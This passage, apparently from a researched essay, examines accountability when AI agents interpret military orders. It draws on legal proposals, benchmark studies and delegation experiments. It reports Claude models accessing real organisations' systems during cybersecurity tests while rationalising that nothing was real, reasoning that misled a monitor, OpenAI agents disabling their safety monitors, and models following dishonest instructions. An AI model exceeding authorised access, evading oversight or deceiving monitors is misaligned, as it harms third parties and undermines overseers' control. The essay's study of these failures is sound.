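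Proposals to close the remaining gap would either make more people criminally liable or provide compensation without requiring that anyone be found guilty. Some would adapt superior responsibility by amending the Rome Statute, making a new treaty or gradually changing military practice. Spadaro objects that such changes would punish commanders for negligence and break the principle that there should be no punishment without guilt. She would rather ensure that a human has enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible.

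Jenks cites another proposal, Geoffrey Corn's "procurement accountability", which would hold the people who approved an agent responsible. Testers would be criminally liable if they knew or should have known that a system might, for example, mistake a school for a command post, and failed to limit that risk when they could have. This would fit the lorry case better if the agent's use of stored observations had been a known weakness. But it is also a negligence standard, and the work on the agent may have taken place years before the war. As Spadaro notes, to convict a developer of a war crime, a prosecutor would have to show that humanitarian law already applied, that the work was connected to the conflict, and that it caused the crime.

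Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argues in *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that these weapons can seriously violate humanitarian law without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She proposes treating such violations as torts, which are civil wrongs usually remedied by compensation, and holding states liable without proof that anyone was at fault. Some legal systems similarly make people who store explosives pay for an explosion even if they were careful. In a 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, she extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks.

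In the bridge case, the driver's family would have to prove only that the state's agent destroyed the lorry, not what the commander knew or how the agent arrived at its interpretation. The army therefore could not reduce its liability by choosing an agent whose reasoning was hard to reconstruct, and having to pay might give it a reason to choose safer agents.

Critics can object that a rich state might treat the payments as a running cost, and that few states would agree to a tribunal that could impose them. Compensation also wouldn't satisfy relatives who want a person held responsible for the death, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to. Crootof's proposal would leave criminal law in place for anyone who was guilty, but it wouldn't help find a guilty person in the bridge case.

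Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, thinks that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it is unlikely to face prosecution. He was writing in November 2026, after a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia that July. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without a link to its operators, failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had chosen a category of target, he writes, "not a victim". He argues for enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons and for liability on the companies that build them.

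The deaths show that a test based on intent suits such weapons poorly, but they are a weaker example of a gap than he suggests. People decided to attack a petrol station with a drone they could not call back, and a court could ask whether the tanks were a lawful target and what the operators did to protect civilians nearby. The drone also seems to have failed at flying rather than at interpreting its orders.

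Making companies liable would reach some of the people who shape how an agent interprets orders. A company could respond that the army chose the settings, wrote the standing instructions and kept the test results secret. It might also demand that the army cover its losses. Taxpayers would then pay, much as they would under Crootof's proposal.

The kind of international obligations he wants would require states to agree, which they failed to do in Geneva later that month. National legislatures could make companies liable without a treaty, but governments that buy military AI from their own companies have a reason not to.

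## Whether a commander can foresee and check the agent's reading

A court may ask whether a commander was virtually certain that a strike would occur, while investigators looking into careless delegation may ask only whether the commander should have expected it. Both answers depend on what the commander could have known before the agent acted. Researchers can measure how agents respond to incomplete instructions, and an army can find out whether its checks would reveal a bad interpretation in time.

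Most published tests involve agents that write software, search the web or do office work. The results don't show how often a military agent will misread an order, but they give an army a rough idea of what to expect from this kind of software until it has tested its own.

### How often agents ask

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old files or undoing a software release. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each job, varying how clearly it stated the action, how clearly it identified the object, and how much damage a mistake could do. They kept everything else the same, so any change in an agent's behaviour came from the wording. They tested five combinations of model and control software on all 2,208 instructions, with nobody approving individual steps.

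The agents asked a question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination, and refused in at most 2.5%. When they acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of cases. After the clearest instructions, which identified a single object, 67.9% of actions were correct and went no further than needed. That share fell to 8.6% for the vaguest instructions, which used phrases such as "the old one" that fitted several objects.

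Agents acted almost as often when a mistake could spread through a live system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). These results give no reason to expect that an agent would be more careful with a lethal order, but most of the models were small, and stronger ones may do better.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models, including several of the strongest available that spring, on 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change means that it should refuse or ask. An agent that decided at random would get both tasks right in no more than 25% of pairs. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 stayed below 50%. A model's skill at completing tasks did little to predict how well it recognized when to refuse or ask.

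Some agents also took an irreversible step before noticing the problem. When told to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight and then reported that no suitable seat existed. A military agent that behaved this way would fire before asking its commander.

One cause may be that models don't act on the ambiguity they can detect. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. Asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised a majority of the ambiguous ones but also flagged many clear ones. When the models were asked to answer the questions instead, even those that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding background passages made the models ask even less often. An agent with a detailed map and live video might also ask less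 often, although neither would show what the commander meant.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from questions they gave to three AI research agents. They based the omissions on 176 real cases in which junior researchers had left something out and added it later. The agents most often showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their answers met fewer of the user's needs, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. A strike report could likewise describe a fuel lorry accurately but rest on a wrong assumption about whether the commander wanted it destroyed.

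A commander can't easily check an agent's reading by adding "ask if unsure" to an order. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models prompted to seek clarification either did so every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. *LHAW* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked too little in 31%.

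Training works better. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and decided correctly whether to ask in about 84% of all cases. The control software also matters. One model Ji and colleagues tested asked in 31.8% of runs with its maker's software and 10.5% with another company's. The people who build and configure an agent therefore have more influence over whether it asks than the officer who gives it an order does.

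A lieutenant might not ask about the lorry either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people rarely asked about ambiguous references and preferred to act on an assumption, while language models sometimes asked.

### The same order on another night

Knowing that agents tend to guess is less useful if the guess changes from one occasion to the next. In 2024, researchers testing language models in simulated military crises found that a model's recommendations often changed when they repeated or reworded a question. Those models are now obsolete. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) ran newer ones through 21 simulated nuclear crises and found sophisticated strategic reasoning. It cautions that 21 games can reveal major patterns but can't firmly establish all of them, and that later models may behave differently. A model that reasons well about a crisis may also still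 interpret the same order differently on different occasions.

An army can measure this by running an order many times in simulation. Suppose an agent would add a civilian lorry to its targets on one night in ten. A single trial would probably miss this. Ten trials would have about a 65% chance of revealing it at least once, and 30 trials about 96%, provided that the trials are independent and resemble the real bridge. A captain with a few minutes to write an order can't run 30 simulations, but headquarters can run them months earlier on typical orders, and has less excuse than the captain if it doesn't.

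### Told that nothing was real

Anthropic's inquiry into its own cybersecurity tests shows how an unclear instruction and a bad interpretation can both contribute to harm. In seven test runs, which the company groups into four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Their instructions were to find a hidden piece of information belonging to a fictional target, and set no limits on where they could look. The models had also been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

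| Model | What its reasoning concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but part of the exercise | Continued in all four of its runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | Continued until the session ended |
| Unreleased research model | The internet was a replica; later, that one company was real | Stopped its attack on that company |
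| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The systems belonged to the exercise | Tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented it, and it went on to a third party's system |

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), Anthropic blamed the first three incidents mainly on the test set-up, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model. Anthropic said the models' false belief was arguably reasonable given their instructions, and it approached the repairs as though it alone were responsible.

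By September, Anthropic still considered the configuration error the proximate cause, but it had also come to fault the models' conduct. It found that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their task when it could cause harm. The strongest support for this finding came from Mythos 5. When investigators showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for about 1% of them.

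The company also criticised its own training and testing, saying that its checks before release had missed the problem. It had dropped some exercises from Mythos 5's training that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers that a mistake. So far this division of fault is Anthropic's own assessment, but the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

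An inquiry into what happened at the bridge might also find fault in two places. A commander's staff might give an agent a false picture of the area and no limits, and the agent might then explain away every sign that the picture was wrong. The staff would be at fault for the briefing, while the fault in the agent's conduct would trace back to the people who trained, tested and approved it. Anthropic could accept responsibility for both parts because it had trained the models and commissioned the tests. Army staff and the agent's developer would work for different organisations, and each would have a reason to emphasise the other's mistake.

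Even the best outcome among the incidents was hard to repeat. When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts. Newer models did better in a simulated version of the tests, but not well. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 33%. The simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show how much an agent's conduct can change when an army installs an update.

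In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety monitoring during internal coding jobs. The company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

### Approving the agent's interpretation

A back-brief gives an inquiry the clearest evidence of who decided what to attack. Once a commander approves a target list that includes civilian fuel lorries, their inclusion is the commander's decision. If the commander deletes the lorries and the agent attacks one anyway, the inquiry turns to the people who built or fielded the agent.

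Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, would require a person to evaluate and approve any choice of target and any attack. They argue that AI systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent. They accept that approval takes time, but think the delay allows for better judgement. The commander at the bridge has time for this approval at midnight, six hours before the deadline, but a crew under missile attack does not.

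Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, imagines an operator who must hold down a button while a defence system engages 1,000 targets in five seconds. The operator formally approves every shot but has no time to assess any of them. Simpson doubts that such a person is responsible for the strikes and thinks it exploitative for the armed forces to make them liable. A log of approvals should therefore record how long the officer had to decide and what was on the screen.

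People also approve requests without much thought when they get too many. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests, according to a company figure that Ji and colleagues cite. Most of those requests may deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but the company gives approval fatigue as a reason for letting the agent do more without asking.

The usefulness of a back-brief also depends on the questions the commander asks. When Anthropic paused the Opus 4.7 run and asked the model whether it had authorisation to access the company's system, it answered yes 75% of the time. When investigators then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not. A commander may therefore learn very little by asking "Do you understand the order?", and it is much better to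 ask "Will you attack any civilian vehicle, and which words allow it?"

Even a careful back-brief can't cover what the agent learns later. In 97 of the 263 pairs that Liu and colleagues built, the reason to stop emerged only while the agent was working. In such cases the agent would have to return for a second approval, which jamming could prevent.

### Keeping a record of the interpretation

When nobody can approve the agent's interpretation in time, the agent can still record it before acting. Annett and Giordano want every system to send its decisions and its operators' inputs to a continuous archive that investigators can review. From such a record, investigators could learn when "fuel lorries" entered the target list and whether any human had seen the change. That evidence could clear a commander who never received the change, or incriminate one who read it and did nothing.

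An agent can state its interpretation and still choose a poor one. In three of the four conditions tested by Wen and colleagues, answers based on a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that hadn't noticed a gap. The agents may have stated assumptions mainly when the gap was serious, which is when they should have asked.

A model's stated reasons may not be what drove its behaviour. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one follow-up question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note that operators would not read. When it was made more obvious that the systems were real, the model wrote more often that they might be, but its actions did not change significantly. If that stated belief had controlled its actions, they should have changed too.

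Stated reasons can also mislead reviewers. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic's investigators made a similar error in July, and the company later regretted making such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their statements.

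An inquiry into the lorry strike should therefore test the statement "vehicle judged to be supplying enemy armour". Investigators could rerun the agent without the stored observation of the other tanker. If it still attacked, the observation probably wasn't the reason. The test can take weeks, and it requires the army to have kept the exact model, settings and sensor data.

### Setting limits beforehand

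Limits set in advance are the most useful check under jamming because they don't need a radio link or a fast decision. A commander could restrict the agent to one road and three strikes, and forbid strikes on civilian vehicles, perhaps in an advance control directive. Whoever sets the limits accepts the range of results possible within them, and if the agent exceeds them, something has malfunctioned. The limits don't prove in either case that anyone chose a particular target.

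Opus 4.7 stopped in every rerun that included an explicit notice that access was forbidden. Without the notice, it engaged the real company's system in about 69% of reruns. But an agent can become less likely to follow such instructions as a task goes on. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the latest thing in its input, but did so in only 40% if three more steps had passed. A commander who writes "no civilian vehicles" at midnight can't assume that the agent will follow the order as reliably at 0520, after hundreds of steps.

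Software outside the model can enforce some limits whatever the model decides, such as preventing a drone from flying beyond a boundary or firing after a set time. Ji and colleagues recommend this kind of barrier for high-risk actions. Their results suggest that the need is greater when a task involves shared controls that affect a whole system. Agents did more than necessary in 60% to 77% of those runs, compared with 14% to 38% of runs where the task involved a single object. But a ban on attacking civilian vehicles is harder to enforce than a boundary, because something still has to decide which vehicles are civilian.

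### The lorry with and without a back-brief

Suppose the commander gives the bridge order at midnight and receives no back-brief. At 0520 the agent attacks the hospital's fuel lorry because it had stored an observation of a similar tanker two nights earlier. The log shows what the commander said and when the lorry became a target, but not what the commander expected. An army that fields such an agent after the tests of 2026 can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it guessing. But a captain whose training course never mentioned the risk can claim not to have foreseen it. Most of the blame would then fall on the people who knew about the tests and did not pass on the warning.

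What an inquiry can learn from a back-brief depends on how detailed it was. If the agent says it will stop "all vehicles supplying the enemy" and the commander approves, the inquiry can establish only that the commander accepted a broad category and let the agent decide which vehicles belonged in it. The commander was careless to do so if there was time to ask for examples.

In a better back-brief, the agent would state that it intends to attack civilian tankers of a certain make because one of them went to an enemy armoured unit. The commander could then challenge the inference or ask whether anyone else nearby needs fuel. An officer who knows about the hospital would remove tankers from the list. An officer who doesn't know, and who approves the strike after reasonable checks, has made an honest mistake, but an inquiry can judge the reasoning of the person who approved it.

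The back-brief helps least if the commander approves a list of only army vehicles at midnight and the agent sees the first tanker lorry at 0300. If the approval fixed the list, the strike breached it, and the commander has good evidence that they never authorised an attack on lorries. If the approval let the agent revise the list when out of contact, the commander accepted the risk that it would add lorries. A back-brief should therefore state whether the agent may change its interpretation later.

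### When surprise is the point

All these checks make an agent more predictable, but Simpson argues that much of AI's military value lies in being unpredictable. His example is the second game between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's 37th move looked like a mistake to expert commentators, and the program estimated the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000, but the move helped AlphaGo win. Simpson calls this "unpredictable brilliance" and expects AI advisers in military headquarters to show it too, for instance by sending a tank where any officer would send infantry.

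When a system's advice contradicts ordinary military principles, a commander can't use those principles to judge it. The commander can only consider how reliable the system has been in general, and Simpson holds that it is mainly the job of the people who tested and authorised the system to establish that. He concludes that a commander who uses the system as directed is not to blame if its advice turns out badly. In his view, the institutions that approved and regulate the system are responsible instead, and sometimes nobody will be blameworthy. He applies this to unsurprising advice as well, and accepts that commanders would also lose their claim to praise.

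If he is right, a back-brief has a military drawback, because commanders will tend to reject interpretations they find strange, including brilliant ones. His conclusion also conflicts with Filler's view that commanders should not delegate lethal action to a system if they can't explain when it is reliable.

The comparison with Go is weaker for interpreting orders than for choosing tactics. The rules of Go defined winning, so AlphaGo never had to work out its goal. An agent at the bridge has to infer part of its goal, and a surprising inference about what the commander wants is usually an error. An army could allow surprises in how the agent moves, where it waits and which drone it sends, while keeping the types of target fixed. This would preserve much of the advantage Simpson describes, although some brilliant plans would presumably depend on a target nobody had thought of.

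Simpson also requires autonomous weapons to put non-combatants, such as the lorry driver, at less risk than an army without them would, and to keep that risk as low as technology allows. An agent that could ask before attacking a civilian vehicle, or hold its fire when it can't ask, would probably pose less risk than one that guesses. If the army could have fielded the more cautious agent and chose the other, the strike fails Simpson's test, even if the agent performed well in exercises.

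## How delegating by goal changes what people order and whom others blame

A back-brief helps only a commander who wants to know how the agent interprets the order, and some may prefer not to know. An officer who would never write "destroy civilian fuel lorries" might write "prevent resupply, whatever it takes" and leave the agent to infer that the lorries are targets. If people give worse orders when a machine works out the means, intent inference affects who gets hurt as well as how an inquiry divides the blame. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of this idea in experiments using dice, electric shocks and simulated drones.

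### Reporting dice through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest evidence in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. They ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, according to a summary by Rahwan (2025), *AI assistants encourage dishonesty*. Most of the main studies used a standard test of honesty in which participants watched ten die rolls and earned one US cent for every point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. The amounts are tiny, but behaviour in this task predicts fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices outside the laboratory.

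The first study randomly assigned 597 Americans to four groups. One group reported the rolls directly, and the other three told a simple program how to report for them.

| How participants reported | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Explicit rules, giving the number to report for each of the six outcomes | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
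| Training data, chosen from three sets of example reports | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| A goal, set on a seven-point dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing maximum accuracy | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same figures. In one study, the odds of honesty were about 13 times higher for people who reported the rolls themselves or wrote rules than for people who chose training data or a goal. In the other, they were about 20 times higher.

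Köbis and colleagues think people cheat less when cheating makes them feel dishonest. Someone writing rules has to spell out the lie, such as telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a two, but someone turning a dial towards profit can get the same money without stating a false number.

The scoring exaggerates the contrast a little, because moving the dial one notch from full accuracy counted as partial cheating. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Participants probably understood what they were requesting. When the researchers asked a separate group what the program would do with each set of training data, the most common answers were correct.

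### How far the dial resembles an order

The people who wrote rules were roughly like a commander with a literal agent, because they had to decide what the machine would do in each case and it did exactly that. The people who set a goal were closer to a commander who states a purpose and leaves the method to the agent. If the comparison holds, an officer who has to write down a shameful instruction may decide not to give it, which is an advantage of literal execution that its defenders rarely mention.

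The comparison with military orders holds only in part. The rules covered every case because a die has only six outcomes, but no order covers everything that might cross a bridge. The program behind the dial raised numbers at random until they reached a total fixed by the setting, so it did not interpret anything. The dial also invited participants to trade honesty for profit, while a commander who says "prevent resupply" has not chosen a point on a scale between obeying the law and winning. Even with explicit rules, there was more cheating than when participants reported in person, which the researchers had not expected.

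The third study poses the most serious difficulty for the comparison. In it, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a language model. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is about the same as with explicit rules and far below the roughly 85% with the dial. People did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. The Pentagon's orchestrator also takes orders in ordinary language, so its interface is closer to the one in this study than to the dial, and the study gives little reason to think that speaking to an AI agent makes commanders less scrupulous.

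Outside readers judged the instructions more harshly than the writers did, and thought about 40% asked for cheating. Most of the difference came from requests for partial cheating, which readers saw in 25% of the instructions and writers in 10%. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Some writers may have been reluctant to admit what they wanted, and some readers may have seen hints that nobody intended. An inquiry into a vague military order would face the same uncertainty about what its writer meant.

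A fourth study used a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then had a human or a machine declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines 82.9%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

### Who refused to cheat

Human and machine agents differed much more when the instructions were openly dishonest. In the dice study, the researchers paid 975 human agents to follow the instructions they received. Across the dice and tax studies, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The four language models carried out about 60% in the tax study and 95% in the dice study.

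Warnings reduced the models' compliance, but how much depended on their wording and position. General reminders about fairness worked well on GPT-4 and poorly on the three others. The most effective warning prohibited misreporting die rolls "under any circumstances" and came at the end of the participant's own instruction. This suggests that bans on particular acts, repeated close to the order, would work better for an army than a general duty to behave well. All four models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often, especially when the request concerns violence rather than a few cents.

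An army that replaces a lieutenant with an agent of either design therefore loses someone who might refuse, as many of the human agents did even though refusing left them worse off. A clear order to do wrong needs no interpretation, and the person who gives it remains responsible for it.

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether delegating to machines makes people more selfish. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people dividing money with someone else gave less when they involved an AI, and those who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Because they chose whether to involve it, selfish intentions may explain part of the difference. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found the opposite in a game where players must contribute to a common fund to avert a shared loss. It also describes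 an older experiment in which people picked human agents who would give away the least money on their behalf, so people delegate unpleasant choices to other humans too.

### Giving orders and passing them on

A commander who feels that a strike is their own act may take more care over it. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency. They can ask people about it, but people like to appear responsible, so psychologists also ask them to estimate the time between an action and its effect. People tend to give shorter estimates when they acted voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

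In *Only giving orders?* (2018), Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard put 36 women into groups of three, who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could earn €0.05 by giving the victim a painful electric shock. In one condition she decided freely, and in the other the commander told her what to do and both of them earned the money. Participants rated their responsibility at 89% as free agents, 81.5% as commanders and 41% as agents under orders. The difference between free agents and commanders was not statistically significant.

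Commanders said they were responsible, but by the indirect measure they felt little more like the author of the shock than a bystander did. They judged the interval to be 477 milliseconds on average, almost the same as when they watched someone else decide (475), whereas free agents judged it to be 437. The same women also ordered slightly more shocks as commanders than they gave as free agents (31.6 out of 60 against 29.2), a difference of about a third of a standard deviation that only just reached statistical significance.

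In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) replaced the human agent with a robot in some rounds. They also added an intermediary who passed on the experimenter's orders. They analysed the behaviour of 38 people in the first study and 48 in the second.

| Role | Felt responsibility, first study | Felt responsibility, second study | Shocks ordered out of 60 |
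|---|---|---|---|
| Commander of a robot | 82% | 86% | 24.1 and 22.6 |
| Commander of a human | 81% | 76% | 24.3 and 22.5 |
| Intermediary to a human | 56% | 56% | Set by the experimenter at 30 |

In the second study, commanders felt more responsible with a robot than with a human, by about half a standard deviation, but there was no clear difference in the first study. They behaved the same way with either. One plausible explanation for the second study's result is that commanders had nobody to share the responsibility with when they used a robot.

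The robot always did exactly what the commander ordered, so it was a strictly literal agent. The ratings are consistent with the claim that people who give orders to such a machine still feel responsible for what it does. They are not evidence of whether commanders would feel the same if the robot sometimes decided for itself whom to shock.

The intermediaries resemble an officer who types a superior's order into an AI agent. They felt much less responsible, though in each study ten of them sometimes refused to pass on an order to shock. If headquarters dictates both the order and the use of the agent, the captain at the bridge may feel like an intermediary but appear in the log as the commander.

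### Cadets with an AI adviser

Unlike these volunteers, soldiers are trained in law and discipline. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, tested 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy as operators of a simulated drone. In the difficult trials, attacking an enemy might kill nearby friendly troops, and holding fire would certainly lead to five friendly deaths. The cadets worked with basic visual help, then with a display of the risk, and finally with a system that recommended whether to attack.

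On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets' average sense of responsibility was 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk display and 59 with recommendations. Both drops from 84 were statistically significant, but the drop from 72 to 59 was not. Neither the proportion of attacks nor the cadets' estimates of time changed significantly. But they chose the option with the lowest expected losses slightly more often with recommendations (96%) than with the risk display (93%).

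This experiment comes closer than the others to varying how much a military machine decides, but the system only gave advice and the cadet always did the firing. Its follow-up, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), varied the kind of advice instead. Cadets' decisions in the difficult trials shifted with the AI's advice, and they felt less responsible whether the AI was aggressive or conservative. In *Split-Second Decisions*, AI support made cadets and officers more likely to follow bad recommendations. They felt less responsible with the AI, but seemed to revise that feeling when it made a mistake.

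Military participants in other studies gave the machine's output little weight. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 81 Australian officer cadets watched video clips and decided whether to shoot an approaching person. Labels in the style of image-recognition software, some of them wrong, had no detectable effect on their decisions. The cadets could see the person themselves, unlike a commander reading a text report. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes *Black Box Warfare*, a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when many bystanders might die, but features that explained the advice reduced their distrust.

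So advice from a machine reduces soldiers' sense of responsibility more consistently than it changes what they do. These results apply most directly to back-briefs, because an agent that proposes an interpretation is giving advice. An officer might reject a bad proposal as readily as the Israeli personnel did, or approve it and feel that the decision was partly the machine's. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) found that a robot adviser could change cadets' moral choices, and that many changed back when the robot then recommended protecting civilians. The sequence in which an agent presents options may therefore affect what a commander approves.

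### Whom observers blame

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) based an experiment on a hypothetical case from Sparrow. The 307 participants, in the United States, Japan and Germany, read that General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but its pilot bombs surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was human for half the participants and an AI "fully capable of taking its own decisions" for the other half. Participants rated the moral responsibility of everyone in the scenario from 1 to 7.

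Participants held the general more responsible when the pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human. The difference was moderate, at 0.58 standard deviations in the United States, 0.70 in Japan and 0.73 in Germany. In the United States and Germany, ratings for the general were clearly above the middle of the scale only in the AI version. Participants also held the AI responsible, though less than they did a human pilot. The average rating for the general and pilot together hardly changed, so the AI seems to have altered how people divided responsibility rather than how much they assigned.

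This finding may not show public support for the view that whoever delegates must answer, because participants knew nothing about how carefully the general had chosen or restricted the aircraft, which that view says an inquiry should examine. They may have blamed him because he was the nearest human, as the idea of a moral crumple zone predicts. Participants also blamed the general less for the AI's crime than they blamed a human pilot for the same act. Kneer and Christen connect this difference with a study by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, which found that superiors can escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

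In *AI in the Sky*, Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz used a different dilemma, in which a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI must either launch a strike that could kill a child or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. People blamed the human far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed the artificial agents about equally for either, according to the summary in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*. If readers assumed that the pilot's superiors wanted the strike, they would have seen cancelling it as going against those superiors. People may not expect the same loyalty from a machine. If so, the public may not judge an agent's departure from an order as it would judge a lieutenant's.

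Neither experiment varied how freely the machine could interpret its order. The AI ignored the general's clear order, which is different from stretching "prevent resupply" to cover a lorry. A direct test would keep the outcome the same, with a dead driver and a destroyed lorry, and vary only how the lorry became a target. In one version the commander's definition would include civilian lorries, and in another the agent would infer from the order's purpose that they were included. A third version could add a back-brief that the commander had approved.

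### Feeling responsible and being responsible

None of these experiments measured whether anyone deserved blame. A commander can be guilty without feeling anything, or feel terrible about an accident nobody could have prevented. Surveys record what people think of an invented general, and a computer doesn't become a moral agent because most of them blame it. The findings still matter to the four positions, but less directly.

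| Finding | Literal execution | Responsibility gap | Whoever delegates answers | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cheat more with a goal dial than with rules | Helps: writing out a bad order deters some people | Hurts: most seem to have known what they were asking for | Helps: leaving the means open is itself a choice | Helps the informed-decision account, since stating the means makes people face them |
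| Models follow openly dishonest instructions | Neutral on blame, but the army loses a check | Hurts in these cases, because the intention is plain | Helps: the order-giver has to supply the restraint | The model fails to track an obvious reason to refuse |
| Commanders of an obedient robot feel responsible | Helps a little | No test, since the robot interpreted nothing | Helps, except where people only pass orders on | Little bearing, since a feeling is not control |
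| Cadets feel less responsible with AI advice | Helps a little, if inferring intent has the same effect | Helps: people may take less care | A warning that a formal duty may not produce care | A warning against relying on approval alone |
| Observers blame the general more for an AI pilot, and blame the AI too | No test | Shows that people want someone to blame, but not that nobody deserves it | Matches public opinion | Little bearing, since people assigned blame without examining control |

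The dice and shock experiments also involved very little money, and it is hard to tell which way that biases the results. People may cheat over 25 cents because it does little harm, and become far more careful when lives are at stake. But a commander whose own soldiers are in danger has a much stronger reason to want a rule broken than anyone in a laboratory.

### Leaving an order vague on purpose

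A person who turns the dial to maximum profit knows roughly what will happen, but the dial makes that knowledge harder to prove. A deliberately vague order doesn't create a responsibility gap, because someone deserves blame, but that person may escape blame.

Suppose the commander at the bridge wants the civilian lorries destroyed but knows that the order should not say so. The commander tells an intent-inferring agent to prevent resupply "whatever it takes", and it attacks the hospital's fuel lorry. If the commander meant this to happen and knew the lorry was civilian, the mental element of the crime is met. But a tired commander who did not want this could have used the same words, and the log of the order would be identical. With a literal agent, the first commander would have had to order the attack on civilian lorries explicitly or let them pass.

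Investigators would need evidence from outside the order. They could ask whether the commander had seen the agent attack lorries on earlier nights and then kept the order's wording or made it vaguer. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easier for people to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A compulsory back-brief would make that claim harder when there is time to read one. If the back-brief is optional, a commander who switched it off despite having a quiet hour before the mission should have to explain why.
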